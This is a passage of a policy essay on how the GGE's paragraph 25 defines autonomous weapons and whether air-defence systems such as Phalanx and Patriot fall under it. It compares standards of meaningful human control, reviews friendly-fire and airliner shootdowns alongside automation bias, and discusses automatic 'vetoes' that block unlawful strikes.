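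In a working paper on target selection, Sari (2026) argues that states should focus less on how the definition links identification, selection and engagement, and more on how the operator and the system divide the work. Even with a genuinely autonomous weapon, people narrow the possible targets using operational, legal and other criteria, so neither identification nor selection is fully automated. On a Phalanx in automatic mode, the crew limits the choice to objects moving at certain speeds, and the computer picks the individual object. Sari's approach would describe this arrangement more accurately than paragraph 25 does, but the gun would probably still fall within the definition.

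C-RAM and the active protection systems on tanks are harder to classify because they engage only incoming projectiles. However, the pellets that destroy a rocket can also kill a soldier standing beside the tank. Paragraph 25 covers these systems if engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life" includes killing a bystander, but not if the phrase refers only to people in or at the target. The chair's recorded understandings leave this open, and the narrower reading is probably the best argument available to a state that wants to exclude such systems without renegotiating the text.

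Patriot is a simpler case. It can shoot down crewed aircraft, and it still has an automatic mode, although the US Army no longer uses that mode. The battery can therefore still do everything paragraph 25 describes.

### The firing lock under paragraph 25

A lock that stops a gun from firing into a hospital's grounds does not identify, select or engage targets. If soldiers aim and fire the gun by hand, the gun and lock together still cannot choose a target, so paragraph 25 covers neither of them.

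If engineers fit the same lock to an automatic gun, it becomes one of the components operating together with the weapon, and a treaty based on paragraph 25 would probably cover it. This was less clear in the earlier drafts, which referred to functionally integrated components. Sari takes this to mean components that the weapon needs to work. A gun can fire without a lock, so a lawyer could have argued that the lock was not part of the system.

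The chair told delegates that the new phrase means the same as the old one, but Sari doubts it. In a network of sensors, computers and launchers, different radars may find the target at different times, so components that can contribute to targeting may count as part of an autonomous weapon, even if they are not themselves weapons or means of warfare. States might then have to subject them to legal review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. Israel had raised a similar concern on 31 August and proposed covering only "integral" components, because weapons often draw on outside information. Russia instead wanted a description that clearly covers systems whose parts are in separate units.

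Air defence depends heavily on networks of this kind. A missile battery may receive tracks from a distant radar, identification replies from aircraft, and flight plans from a civilian control centre, which help the crew avoid shooting down an airliner. Sari's literal reading comes close to treating the control centre's computer as part of a lethal autonomous weapon system because it supplies those plans, which would be a strange result.

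### States that want defensive systems left out

Czechia's delegate made the most direct objection on 31 August, warning against interpretations that would automatically cover defensive systems working under strict time constraints against incoming threats. The delegate gave the examples of air and missile defence and active protection systems for vehicles, which protect civilians, infrastructure and troops.

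Czechia wanted the GGE to consider what people and machines each do in a particular operation, and did not propose a list of exempt weapons. It also wanted the GGE to distinguish setting criteria for targets from choosing particular targets. That distinction does not help its case much, because in automatic interception people set the criteria and the machine chooses which incoming missile to intercept. Under Czechia's test, these systems therefore fall within the description.

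A test based on design would exclude more defensive systems. China did not want the talks to cover long-standing weapons that international law already regulates, and it proposed limiting the description to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". Phalanx was designed to destroy missiles, so China's wording would probably exclude it. The wording might also exclude a drone built to destroy tanks, because its makers could say they designed it to destroy vehicles.

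Israel wanted "designed to" instead of "can", and argued that weapons treaties normally define weapons by their intended use. India also preferred "designed to" but did not insist. It pointed out that the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons uses a different phrase, "primarily designed to", which has caused disputes.

The chair answered with an example from the Second World War. The 88-millimetre gun was an anti-aircraft weapon until soldiers discovered it was also their most effective anti-tank gun. Norway added that designers' intentions are hard to prove, and that most weapons are built to cause a physical effect that people can use for different purposes. Switzerland and Ireland also opposed a design test.

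Their objection applies especially to the newest interceptors. If a treaty exempted Ukraine's interceptor drones because of their design, the exemption would still apply when a crew used one to attack a truck.

Even given the chair's example, states could exempt weapons that can hit only uncrewed projectiles, regardless of what their designers intended. This would be a capability test like the one they adopted. But software may be all that prevents such a weapon from firing at other targets. C-RAM uses the same gun as the shipboard Phalanx, which can also fire at boats, so an inspector would have to examine C-RAM's software as well as its gun.

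The dispute over lethality was partly about the same question. Russia wanted the description to mention causing death, because otherwise it would also cover weapons that damage only infrastructure. The United States, India and Israel asked for the words "with lethal force". Panama objected that IHL does not define lethal force and protects civilians from injury as well as death. The adopted phrase about loss of life, read together with subparagraph (b), is a compromise that covers only weapons able to kill, but covers them even when they kill no one.

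The United States operates Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, but it did not ask for an exemption for any of them when it commented on the paragraph that morning. It even offered wording to confirm that a system still fits the description when someone sets criteria for a target, as an American crew does when it switches on an Aegis doctrine.

### States that want a broad definition

Norway argued for covering defensive systems and permitting them. It understood why some delegations wanted to exclude close-in weapon systems, which have caused little controversy. But it saw no problem in covering them, because in its view they raise no particular concerns about human judgement and control. It preferred to leave doubtful cases to the operative rules. It also argued that states will find it easier to narrow a broad definition later than to widen a narrow one.

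Pakistan supported this approach, pointing out that the definition in paragraph 25 does not itself prohibit, permit or require anything, because the legal consequences come from other paragraphs. Chile likewise stressed that a system may fit the description without being one that states should ban, and added that the description is not limited to systems using artificial intelligence. The description can therefore cover a decades-old gun with a simple computer.

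If a treaty's definition is broad enough to cover interceptors, a state with many of them has to trust that the other paragraphs will stay lenient. If negotiators in 2028 required a person to approve each target, a crew facing several supersonic missiles at once might have only a few seconds for each approval. A state whose naval guns met the definition would have to accept that risk, stay out of the treaty or demand a special rule. The CCW's consensus procedure reduces this danger, since any party can block such a requirement. But states that give up on consensus could negotiate elsewhere and keep the broad definition.

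Cuba's position gives the worry some basis. Cuba argued that choosing a specific target during planning does not guarantee meaningful human control at the time of the attack. It wanted the paragraph to require such control over the weapon's whole life cycle, from design to attack, before any system could qualify for an exclusion. Ukraine, which depends on air defence every night, warned by contrast that judgement and control are not absolute and that the rules have to suit realistic combat. Its delegate said an instrument would work only if states were ready to accept it.

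Brazil, Ireland and New Zealand focused on narrowing the exception for chosen targets. New Zealand added that the exception should not free any system from safeguards that would otherwise be relevant. On that view, a crew that manually selects a missile as a target would still need training, a clear display and a commander who is accountable for the result.

### The ICRC's two rules

The ICRC also wants a broad description of autonomous weapons but would regulate them according to their targets. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two additions to the GGE's text. One would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The other would limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature.

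The ICRC lists missiles first among such objectives, followed by tanks, military radars and warships. It chose this category because the legal status of these objects rarely changes between a weapon's activation and its strike.

Under the ICRC's rules, Phalanx could fire automatically at missiles, Iron Dome at rockets, and an active protection system at a grenade. The drone that hunts for tanks could also remain lawful, although it is plainly an initiating system. The rules therefore allow interception without defining what counts as defence. They also avoid the problem of the 88-millimetre gun, because they would apply to the gun whatever its target.

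The restriction would be harder to apply to small drones, because soldiers often use quadcopters sold in ordinary shops. Such a drone becomes a military objective because of how the enemy uses it, so it may not be one by nature. If it is not, the ICRC's wording would bar an automated turret from shooting at it unless a person chose the target. Soldiers could argue that a drone with a grenade strapped underneath has become a weapon, and so a military objective by nature, but a turret's radar may not be able to detect the grenade.

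The GGE's December draft contained a restriction of this kind, under which states were to restrict the use of autonomous weapons to "military objects", a vaguer phrase than the ICRC's. According to the ICRC, the later draft dropped the restriction altogether. The ICRC considers this omission and the lack of a ban on targeting people serious weaknesses, but it still urged states to adopt the text and start negotiations from it.

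### Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots

Campaigners put most of their effort into protecting people from autonomous weapons that target them. In its statement of 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked states to extend the prohibitions to these weapons, but was willing to leave that change for later negotiations. Meanwhile, it wanted the group to keep its detailed description of human control, which included limits on targets, time, space and the number of engagements; a rule that only a human can change the mission parameters; and the ability to deactivate the weapon.

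Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, told the GGE that paragraph 25 was workable, but feared that states might read the description too narrowly and leave out weapons the rules should cover. It backed the ICRC's wording on groups of targets. It called the whole set of elements a bare minimum because they did not address anti-personnel weapons. It also mentioned reports of civilian casualties from systems already on the battlefield.

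Neither statement mentions missile defence. A ban on weapons that target people would still allow the use of Phalanx against missiles, and a crew could probably meet the conditions that Human Rights Watch listed. But neither organisation asked to exempt defensive systems, and both wanted the broad description. Their position is compatible with Norway's view that interceptors are covered but remain lawful.

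The burden on an air-defence crew depends on which conditions remain, and the adopted report contains fewer than the drafts did. Human Rights Watch attributes the cuts to certain states, including Russia and the United States. The final version does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, or design and development. It refers only to international humanitarian law, whereas earlier versions referred to international law more widely. The report still affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement.

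The requirement of reliability might have mattered a good deal for interceptors, which can kill aircrews by misidentifying their aircraft, as Patriot did in 2003. If states drop the requirement, a definition that covers Patriot becomes easier to accept, but it gives less protection to people flying nearby.

### What American policy exempts

The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomy in weapon systems since November 2012, when Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09. As of March 2026, the latest revision dated from January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

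The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the directive sorts weapons by what the operator does. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. If the system is supervised, operators can monitor and halt an engagement. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected, and this category includes fire-and-forget missiles. The GGE's exception for a specific target or specific group of targets makes almost the same distinction, so the American delegation had little reason to oppose it.

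A Pentagon directive normally requires senior officials to approve a new autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. It exempts several kinds of system from this review. The exemption most relevant to air defence covers operator-supervised systems that select and engage "materiel targets" for local defence "to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" on an installation, or on a vehicle or vessel with people aboard. The 2023 revision added an exemption for supervised systems that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations.

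A supervised Phalanx firing at a missile meets every part of this test. Other cases fit less well:

- A Patriot battery can defend an area many kilometres across, which stretches the word "local".
- An attack boat is materiel, but it has a crew, and the gun's rounds will kill them.
- A single slow drone is neither time-critical in the way a missile is nor a saturation attack. An army that automates its turrets to save on crew would find it difficult to rely on the exemption.

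The exemption removes only the special review by senior officials. The weapon still needs testing and an ordinary legal review, and its design must still let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American policy therefore treats the ship's gun as an autonomous weapon but makes it easier to approve. The British assurance of 2013 did not cover the gun, because it promised a human decision only for "offensive systems".

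The American directive is more precise than the British promise, which depended on the single word "offensive". The directive specifies the kind of target, the kind of attack and the need for a supervisor. But the word "appropriate" has no fixed meaning, and the Pentagon decides what satisfies it and can rewrite the directive without asking any other state.

The directive's categories work best for weapons with a narrow job. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the most urgent issue is the spread of modern AI into many more military settings than older, more bounded autonomous systems reached. It mentions reports that American forces used Anthropic's language model Claude in Operation Absolute Resolve and in the war with Iran, through a military platform called the Maven Smart System.

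Software that helps staff officers sort information does not engage targets, so it is not an autonomous weapon under the directive. It could come under paragraph 25 only as a component operating together with a weapon, and Australia told the GGE that it did not read the text as intended to cover decision-support systems. If Australia is right, a treaty built on paragraph 25 would regulate Phalanx when it fires by itself at a missile, but not a program that recommends a building as a target to an officer, who then orders the strike.

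## Whether people control a system that fires in seconds

When a ship's gun fires automatically at a missile, a navy can say that two people control it. The captain chose the automatic mode and set its limits, and a sailor at the console can stop it. Whether this is meaningful human control depends on the definition, and supporters of the phrase have defined it in several incompatible ways.

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) describes a person who fires a weapon by pressing a button each time a light bulb comes on. The person knows nothing about the target, so this is not meaningful control. An operator who approves whatever a missile battery recommends may not have much more control.

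### Article 36 and the size of an attack

Article 36, the British group that introduced the phrase "meaningful human control", wants humans to control individual attacks, each of which may include several targets. How strict this requirement is depends on how much shooting counts as one attack. Richard Moyes of Article 36 told the ICRC's 2016 meeting that an attack needs limits in space and time, because otherwise a commander could approve a whole campaign in one decision and never assess the strikes within it.

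Moyes argued that a commander needs technology that is predictable, reliable and understandable to its users in order to assess an attack. The commander also has to know which objects will trigger the weapon, what its force does when it lands, and who is in the area. This knowledge goes out of date as people and vehicles move around, so the commander has less control when the weapon operates over a larger area or for a longer time.

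Suppose a captain expects a missile attack, checks that no airliner is due within range, and puts Phalanx in automatic mode for 20 minutes. The captain knows what will trigger the gun and what is nearby, and could reasonably treat everything it fires at in that time as one attack, so nobody has to judge each missile. After a week in automatic mode, most of what the captain knew would be out of date, and Moyes would want somebody able to intervene in time. He did not say where between 20 minutes and a week the limit falls, and he acknowledged that existing law does not settle it.

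The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts critical of autonomous weapons, proposed a much stricter standard in 2014. As Horowitz and Scharre recount, it would require a commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area", someone to think actively about the target with enough time to deliberate, and a quick way to call off the attack. This standard requires a person who can judge each shot. No crew could meet it if four supersonic missiles arrived together and an operator had three and a half seconds for each. Horowitz and Scharre object that commanders have lacked a full picture of the target area since the catapult, and that a rock can't be called back once thrown.

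### A standard that existing weapons can meet

Horowitz and Scharre based their own standard on how soldiers already use weapons. A fighter pilot who fires at an enemy beyond visual range may have only seconds to decide and relies entirely on sensors and computers, yet Horowitz and Scharre consider the pilot to be in control. They conclude that operators must make informed, conscious decisions and know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to judge whether their action is lawful. They also require that the weapon be properly designed and tested, and that its operators be properly trained.

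A supervised interceptor can pass this test. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with such systems. They observed that people control these systems by setting the rules of engagement, deciding when to switch them on, and monitoring them so they can be switched off. Nobody has to press a button for each target. Horowitz and Scharre argue that states are unlikely to adopt a definition that rules out weapons they already use without controversy, and that such a definition would miss whatever is new about autonomy.

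The weakness of this method is that existing practice will nearly always meet a standard drawn from it. A weapon can still fail the standard through poor testing or training, though. Horowitz and Scharre cite the Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003 as a real example of an accountability gap, in which a weapon hits the wrong target and nobody answers for it. Patriot was a widely accepted weapon with a crew at the controls. Their think tank, the Center for a New American Security, was cautious about turning the idea into law. In a statement for the Geneva talks a month later, CNAS (2015) took no position on whether the concept was useful or necessary, or whether states should adopt it.

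### Control graded by type of system

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, give up the search for a single standard. They adapt a scale of five levels from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

- L1: a person selects the target and starts the attack.
- L2: a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
- L3: a program selects the target and a person has to approve it.
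- L4: a program selects and engages targets, while a person supervises and can override it.
- L5: a program does all this with no human involvement after activation.

The default would be L1 or L2. States could agree on exceptions, written as rules that depend on the system's mission, where it operates and how it works. One exception would allow L4 for defending sites or vehicles with people in them, and Amoroso and Tamburrini name Phalanx, Iron Dome and the German gun system MANTIS as examples. They rule out L5. ICRAC published this proposal, which an air-defence crew could meet far more easily than the standard ICRAC put forward in 2014.

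At every level, Amoroso and Tamburrini want human control to prevent breaches of the law when the machine goes wrong, keep somebody accountable, and leave decisions about life and death to a moral agent. An override can prevent breaches only if the operator has time to use it. A tank crew has 0.4 seconds to respond to a rocket fired from 100 metres away. The tank's active protection system is nominally at L4, because the crew can switch it off, but during the engagement it is at L5. Their proposal therefore needs either a further exception for such systems or a rule barring tank crews from using them.

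The exception also depends on what the weapon protects. It would not cover a gun that guards an uncrewed boat, although American policy has exempted supervised systems of that kind from special review since 2023. Patriot is a harder case because it may defend a crowded base, which fits the exception, while firing at a crewed aircraft.

### Human reasons and a person who understands

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, adopt a theory of moral responsibility on which people control their own actions if the process that leads to an action would respond to a good reason for acting differently. Someone with a phobia may lack this control, because they can see the reason and still be unable to act on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same test to people and machines working together, and derive two conditions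 for meaningful human control.

The *tracking* condition requires the whole system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. A system can get good results without meeting this condition. For example, software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies performed very well, but it turned out to be detecting the snow behind the wolves, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

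Phalanx raises the same difficulty. The captain uses it to stop missiles, but the gun reacts to speed and course. Over an empty sea this makes no difference, because nothing else flies fast towards the ship. If a friendly jet might return on the same course, the gun responds to the wrong property, even on days when no jet appears. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that engineers can solve such problems by changing the surroundings, for example by giving self-driving cars lanes separate from pedestrians. A navy can similarly keep its own aircraft out of the gun's sector.

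The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and realises that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person does not have to be present when it fires. A commander can be responsible for a shot because of an earlier decision to activate the weapon, just as a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because of a decision made while sober.

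The same person has to understand the machine's limits and accept responsibility for what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which programmers know a machine's limits but leave responsibility to the commander, who accepts it but overestimates the machine. Nobody is then in control, even if everyone involved is acting in good faith.

The table sets out what each standard would require of a crew that wanted to rely on control exercised in advance.

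| Standard | Can limits set in advance be enough? | What a person must be able to do during the engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Yes, if the attack is limited in place and time | Intervene, if the system runs for long |
| ICRAC, 2014 | No | Deliberate about the target and call off the attack |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Largely, with a tested weapon and a trained crew | For supervised systems, switch off if the situation changes |
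| Amoroso and Tamburrini | No, although states may agree to drop approval of each shot | Override the system |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Yes, if both conditions hold | Nothing in every case; it depends on the system and its surroundings |

A commander can therefore meet most of these standards without judging each shot, provided the advance decision rests on good knowledge of the weapon and the airspace. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* recommends a test of time, geography and discernment. The commander can fix the time and geography in advance, but discernment is harder to guarantee, and it failed in each of the shootdowns described next.

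### Patriot, Iran Air 655 and Ukraine International 752

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reconstructs several cases in which air defences destroyed the wrong aircraft. Three of these cases differ in how much time the crew had and where the mistake began.

| | Patriot and a British Tornado, 2003 | Aegis and Iran Air 655, 1988 | Tor-M1 and Ukraine International 752, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
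| Mode | Automatic mode was standard, but the crew launched the missile | The captain decided to fire | Uncertain, probably manual |
| What the machine displayed | A radar-seeking missile, with no friendly reply | A climbing aircraft of unknown type | A radar target, which the operator took for a cruise missile |
| What the crew did | Accepted the classification and fired | Reported a descending fighter and fired | Failed to reach headquarters and fired |
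| Time available | About one minute | About four minutes | About ten seconds |
| Deaths | 2 | 290 | 176 |
| Where the error began | Machine classification | Human misreading, with a confusing display | Human identification and set-up |

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a returning Royal Air Force Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters. The battery sent a friend-or-foe query, received no reply and shot the aircraft down. The British inquiry found that Patriot's criteria for such missiles covered the many types in use worldwide instead of those Iraq was known to have, which made a false match more likely. It also listed as contributing factors the Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment, the Patriot crew's training and the fact that the battery was operating by itself.

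The Patriot system made the first mistake, but its crew had about a minute to catch it. According to the inquiry, the army trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The officer who made the decision was a 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training.

Eleven days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot. In automatic mode, a battery set to ready could fire before its operator had assessed the particular aircraft. These two shootdowns made up 18 per cent of Patriot's 11 engagements in the campaign. Between them, a battery also locked its radar onto an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery.

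Bode and Watts report that the army already knew Patriot's classification was unreliable. It treated this as a software problem that would soon be solved and did not explain the weakness to operators. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the friend-or-foe equipment had also performed badly in many exercises. This closely resembles the gap that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe, because the people who knew the system's limits were not the ones deciding whether to fire.

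On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that both airliners and military aircraft used. It appeared on the ship's radar at 10:47. The crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and sent radio warnings but got no answer. Four minutes later the captain decided to fire.

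Pentagon investigators concluded that the ship's Aegis system had performed as designed. Aegis could not determine the type of aircraft, so people had to. Its data showed the airliner climbing, but sailors told the captain it was descending, and a senior officer who could have checked did not. The investigators thought combat stress had probably contributed.

The design of the display may also have contributed. Aegis first labelled the airliner track 4474, then changed the label to 4131 and gave the old number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. The captain did not know about the change, and anyone who asked for track 4474 could have received data about the wrong aircraft. After the disaster the navy spent seven years on research and changed the displays, so "human error" is at best a partial explanation.

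The frigate USS Sides was nearby and received the same data over a radio link, although it did not have Aegis. Its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter. The comparison suggests that a person can judge well in those few minutes, but also that a person who has the final decision, as on the Vincennes, may still judge badly.

On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq, an Iranian Tor-M1 battery shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, a Boeing 737 that had just left Tehran. Iran's air defences were on their highest alert, and headquarters had warned them several times that cruise missiles were coming. A Revolutionary Guards commander said the operator mistook the airliner for one of those missiles and tried to ask for permission, but communications failed. The operator had about ten seconds to interpret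 the radar data.

Iran's civil aviation authority reported in 2021 that the crew had moved the launcher without realigning it properly, so the airliner appeared on the wrong bearing, and that the operator had fired without authorisation. A Canadian government review the same year found no evidence of a planned attack but blamed Iranian incompetence and recklessness. If the launcher was misaligned, the crew's mistake made the radar picture false, and the operator then misread it.

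It is not certain which mode the crew was using. Bode and Watts infer manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that it should not have matched the system's own criteria. If they are right, automatic mode might have avoided this mistake. But they also quote a description of Tor's automatic mode in which it targets everything it does not recognise as friendly. If that description is accurate, the airliner would have been in danger in either mode.

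The battery that shot down the Tornado and the Tor were both cut off from the wider picture of air traffic. The launcher that destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people, probably was too. It was a Buk, a Soviet-designed system that normally works with a separate radar and command vehicle, but this one was operating without them. An operator who is cut off in this way may get no new information from having more time.

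Better connections do not remove the danger of shooting down friendly aircraft. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for an anti-ship missile. The jet's two crew members ejected and survived. A second missile from the cruiser narrowly missed another jet. In an investigation released in December 2025, the navy blamed too little joint training with the carrier group, poor cohesion within the group, and a cruiser crew that did not challenge the decision forcefully enough.

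### Why crews believe the screen

Psychologists call excessive trust in automated advice automation bias, and the Patriot crews' training in effect taught it. The Defense Science Board noted that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that training encouraged operators to trust the software, as they would need to in a heavy missile attack. According to Bode and Watts, the US Army became so confident in the automatic mode after 1991 that it reduced both the training and the experience level of its crews.

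Supervision is also difficult. During a quiet watch the operator has almost nothing to do, and their attention drifts. When an attack comes, they suddenly have to understand several tracks and judge a computer's reasoning without having followed each step. An operator who rarely makes these decisions by hand also gets little practice at them.

The effect can be strong in laboratory experiments. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a study of 80 students who monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without one. When the aid gave wrong advice that the gauges contradicted, students with the aid followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

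Students at a simulator are a poor substitute for a trained missile crew. In 2024 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reported a larger study with a task closer to air defence, although its participants were not trained crews either. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. People with a little more knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If soldiers behave similarly, a short course could make a crew trust the system more without making them any better at spotting its mistakes.

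Even a very accurate system can mislead its crew. Suppose a battery detects every real missile and mislabels only one friendly aircraft in 1,000 as a missile. If 10,000 friendly flights and 10 enemy missiles pass within its range, it will produce 20 warnings, and half of them will be false. If commanders route friendly aircraft elsewhere so that only 100 fly past, about one warning in 100 from the same software will be false, and the operator can be much more confident that a warning is real. These figures are invented, but they show why control exercised in advance can do more than an alert operator.

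Telling crews to be more sceptical would not solve the problem either. On the Vincennes, Aegis had the correct altitude trend, but the crew acted on an incorrect one. Operators need to know when the machine is likely to be wrong, which requires telling them about its known faults.

### Whether air defence has lowered the standard

Bode and Watts argue more broadly, from these cases and a catalogue of 28 air defence systems, that human control over such systems has become "meaningless" in two senses. First, operators cannot deliberate during an engagement because the systems are too fast and complex. Several of the short-range systems in the catalogue can reportedly go from detection to firing in about six seconds. Second, operators have moved over the decades from operating the weapons to monitoring them, as engineers have automated more of the tasks.

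According to Bode and Watts, this practice has created an unspoken norm. After armies have used such systems for enough years, an operator with a few seconds to veto the system's fire comes to seem like adequate control, and no government has to argue for this in public. A treaty that required "appropriate" human control might then endorse what crews already do.

Officially, however, states have been moving towards an explicit commitment to human control. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode 2025) finds that this commitment has become a soft legal norm, a standard that is not itself binding but rests on rules that are. Governments can sincerely support it while their air-defence crews follow a weaker standard of control.

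Horowitz and Scharre's method is a good example of what worries Bode and Watts. They start with weapons that states use without controversy and require the definition of control to fit them. If those weapons have already weakened control, the definition will accept that weakened control as sufficient. Even some campaigners accept some of these weapons, and Bode and Watts cite a Stop Killer Robots document among the sources that treat Phalanx and Iron Dome as unproblematic.

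The evidence that a norm exists is weaker than the evidence about the accidents. Bode and Watts chose cases in which air defence had failed, so their study cannot show how often supervision works. Their catalogue relies on public sources, including manufacturers' advertising, and they acknowledge that crews may not use every automatic capability a system has. States have also reacted to failures. For example, the US Navy changed the Aegis displays, and the US Army tightened Patriot's rules of engagement. Bode and Watts consider such changes tactical and say no deeper reassessment followed.

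Defenders reply that these systems are bounded and supervised, and that they save lives. Watts himself told the British parliament that air defences have protected British forces within set control parameters for decades. Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler (2014) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations* that the automatic modes exist for massed attacks. An operator who insisted on judging every missile in such an attack would let some through.

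Holding fire can also be deadly. In May 1987, 14 months before the Vincennes shot down the airliner, the crew of the frigate USS Stark watched an Iraqi jet for an hour, and the captain decided not to engage it. The jet fired two missiles that killed 37 sailors. The US Navy then gave captains in the Gulf more freedom to fire, and Bode and Watts consider this important context for the decision on the Vincennes.

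The reply is convincing for a gun that protects one ship from missiles over a stretch of sea that the captain has checked. The objects that fit its narrow limits are nearly always missiles, so a sailor's approval of each shot would add little. The reply is much less convincing for long-range batteries in airspace that airliners and friendly jets also use. The limits set in advance leave much undecided there, and the supervisor has to judge the rest in whatever time remains.

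Bode and Watts want a treaty to require that operators understand how the system selects targets and where it goes wrong, know what is happening around them, and can question its output as well as abort an attack. A Patriot crew in 2003 would have benefited from all of this. But if operators had to be able to question the output before each shot, automatic fire at a supersonic missile would be ruled out, because nobody can do that in three and a half seconds. Phalanx would meet the requirement if a captain could satisfy it by questioning the gun's settings before switching it on, but Bode and Watts regard control at the moment of use as decisive and give less weight to earlier stages.

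Restoring that control can make a weapon less effective. After the shootdowns of 2003, Patriot crews had to get specific authorisation from the air force's controlling authority before each engagement. That gave someone with a better view of friendly aircraft the chance to stop a mistake. Hawley, the army psychologist, wrote that the rule also "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission.

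## Whether an automatic veto needs human control

The authorisation rule that sidelined Patriot in 2003 let one officer refuse another officer's shot. An automatic veto gives that power to a machine. One argument for exempting such machines from any rule on human control is that the demand for human control concerns decisions to apply force, and a veto can only stop uses of force that a person has ordered.

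The argument works well for a lock on a gun that soldiers aim and fire by hand, but less well when the machine has to recognise what it must not hit, or when soldiers change how they shoot because of the machine.

### Minimally just AI

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, make the proposal that best fits the argument. They want weapons to carry software that recognises protected people and objects and blocks strikes on them. They call this minimally just AI, or MinAI.

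People would still choose the target and send it to the weapon. As the weapon approached, its software would check the target area for protected symbols, protected sites and signs of surrender. If it found one that the planners had not expected, the weapon could "disobey a target order" and switch to a failsafe, such as aborting the strike. It would also log the event for later review.

Galliott and Scholz contrast MinAI, which would have only a short list of fixed prohibitions, with maximally just AI, or MaxAI. MaxAI would work out what is permissible and what is obligatory, so it could make sure that a required attack takes place. They regard Arkin's ethical governor as the most advanced prototype of MaxAI because it reasons about proportionality and rules of engagement. Devitt, Scholz and colleagues say in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) that MinAI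 could make "life" decisions, whereas MaxAI could make "life and death" decisions.

The difference matters most when the software fails. If MinAI misses a red cross, the weapon hits the hospital, as it would have done without the software. By contrast, a machine that picks its own lawful targets may begin an attack that nobody ordered if it mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier. But because MinAI's list is short, a target it does not block may still be unlawful. For example, a strike on a family in an unmarked car would go ahead because they match nothing on the list.

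Devitt and colleagues explain why such a veto might be worth having. They cite an analysis of more than 2,000 civilian casualty incidents that attributed the vast majority to human error. Soldiers missed signs that civilians were present, or mistook civilians for fighters. In 2015 American forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan even though it was on their no-strike list.

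These cases are the best argument for the exemption. If the law required an operator to confirm every veto, the decision would go back to the person who had just made the mistake.

It is less certain whether the software can do the job. In Devitt and colleagues' examples, it outlines tents and vehicles in a video and looks for red crosses inside the outlines. They hope to detect surrender as a sequence in which a person holds a gun, drops it and raises their hands. Sample images cannot show how often the software fails. Devitt and colleagues also note that many pilots use infrared sensors, on which a coloured cross may not stand out.

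### Whether the demand covers only decisions to use force

Much of the campaign literature supports the narrow reading. Stop Killer Robots objects that an autonomous weapon, once activated, can apply force for a time "without additional human approval". *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, expresses the same concern in its title. Article 36's original demand also supports the narrow reading, since a successful veto leaves no attack to control.

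*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, distinguishes whether a system is directly involved in applying lethal force from how much decision-making people delegate to it. People often confuse the two. The study holds that human control matters most when a system is both lethal and highly autonomous. An automatic veto can be highly autonomous, but it applies no force.

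Other definitions are broader. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, describes autonomous weapons as ones that may act independently in "kill–no–kill decisions", and a veto is a decision not to kill. But the entry also requires the weapon to select and engage targets, which a veto alone does not do. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) defines human control as direct oversight of, and intervention in, "a system's actions", and does not limit those actions to the use of force.

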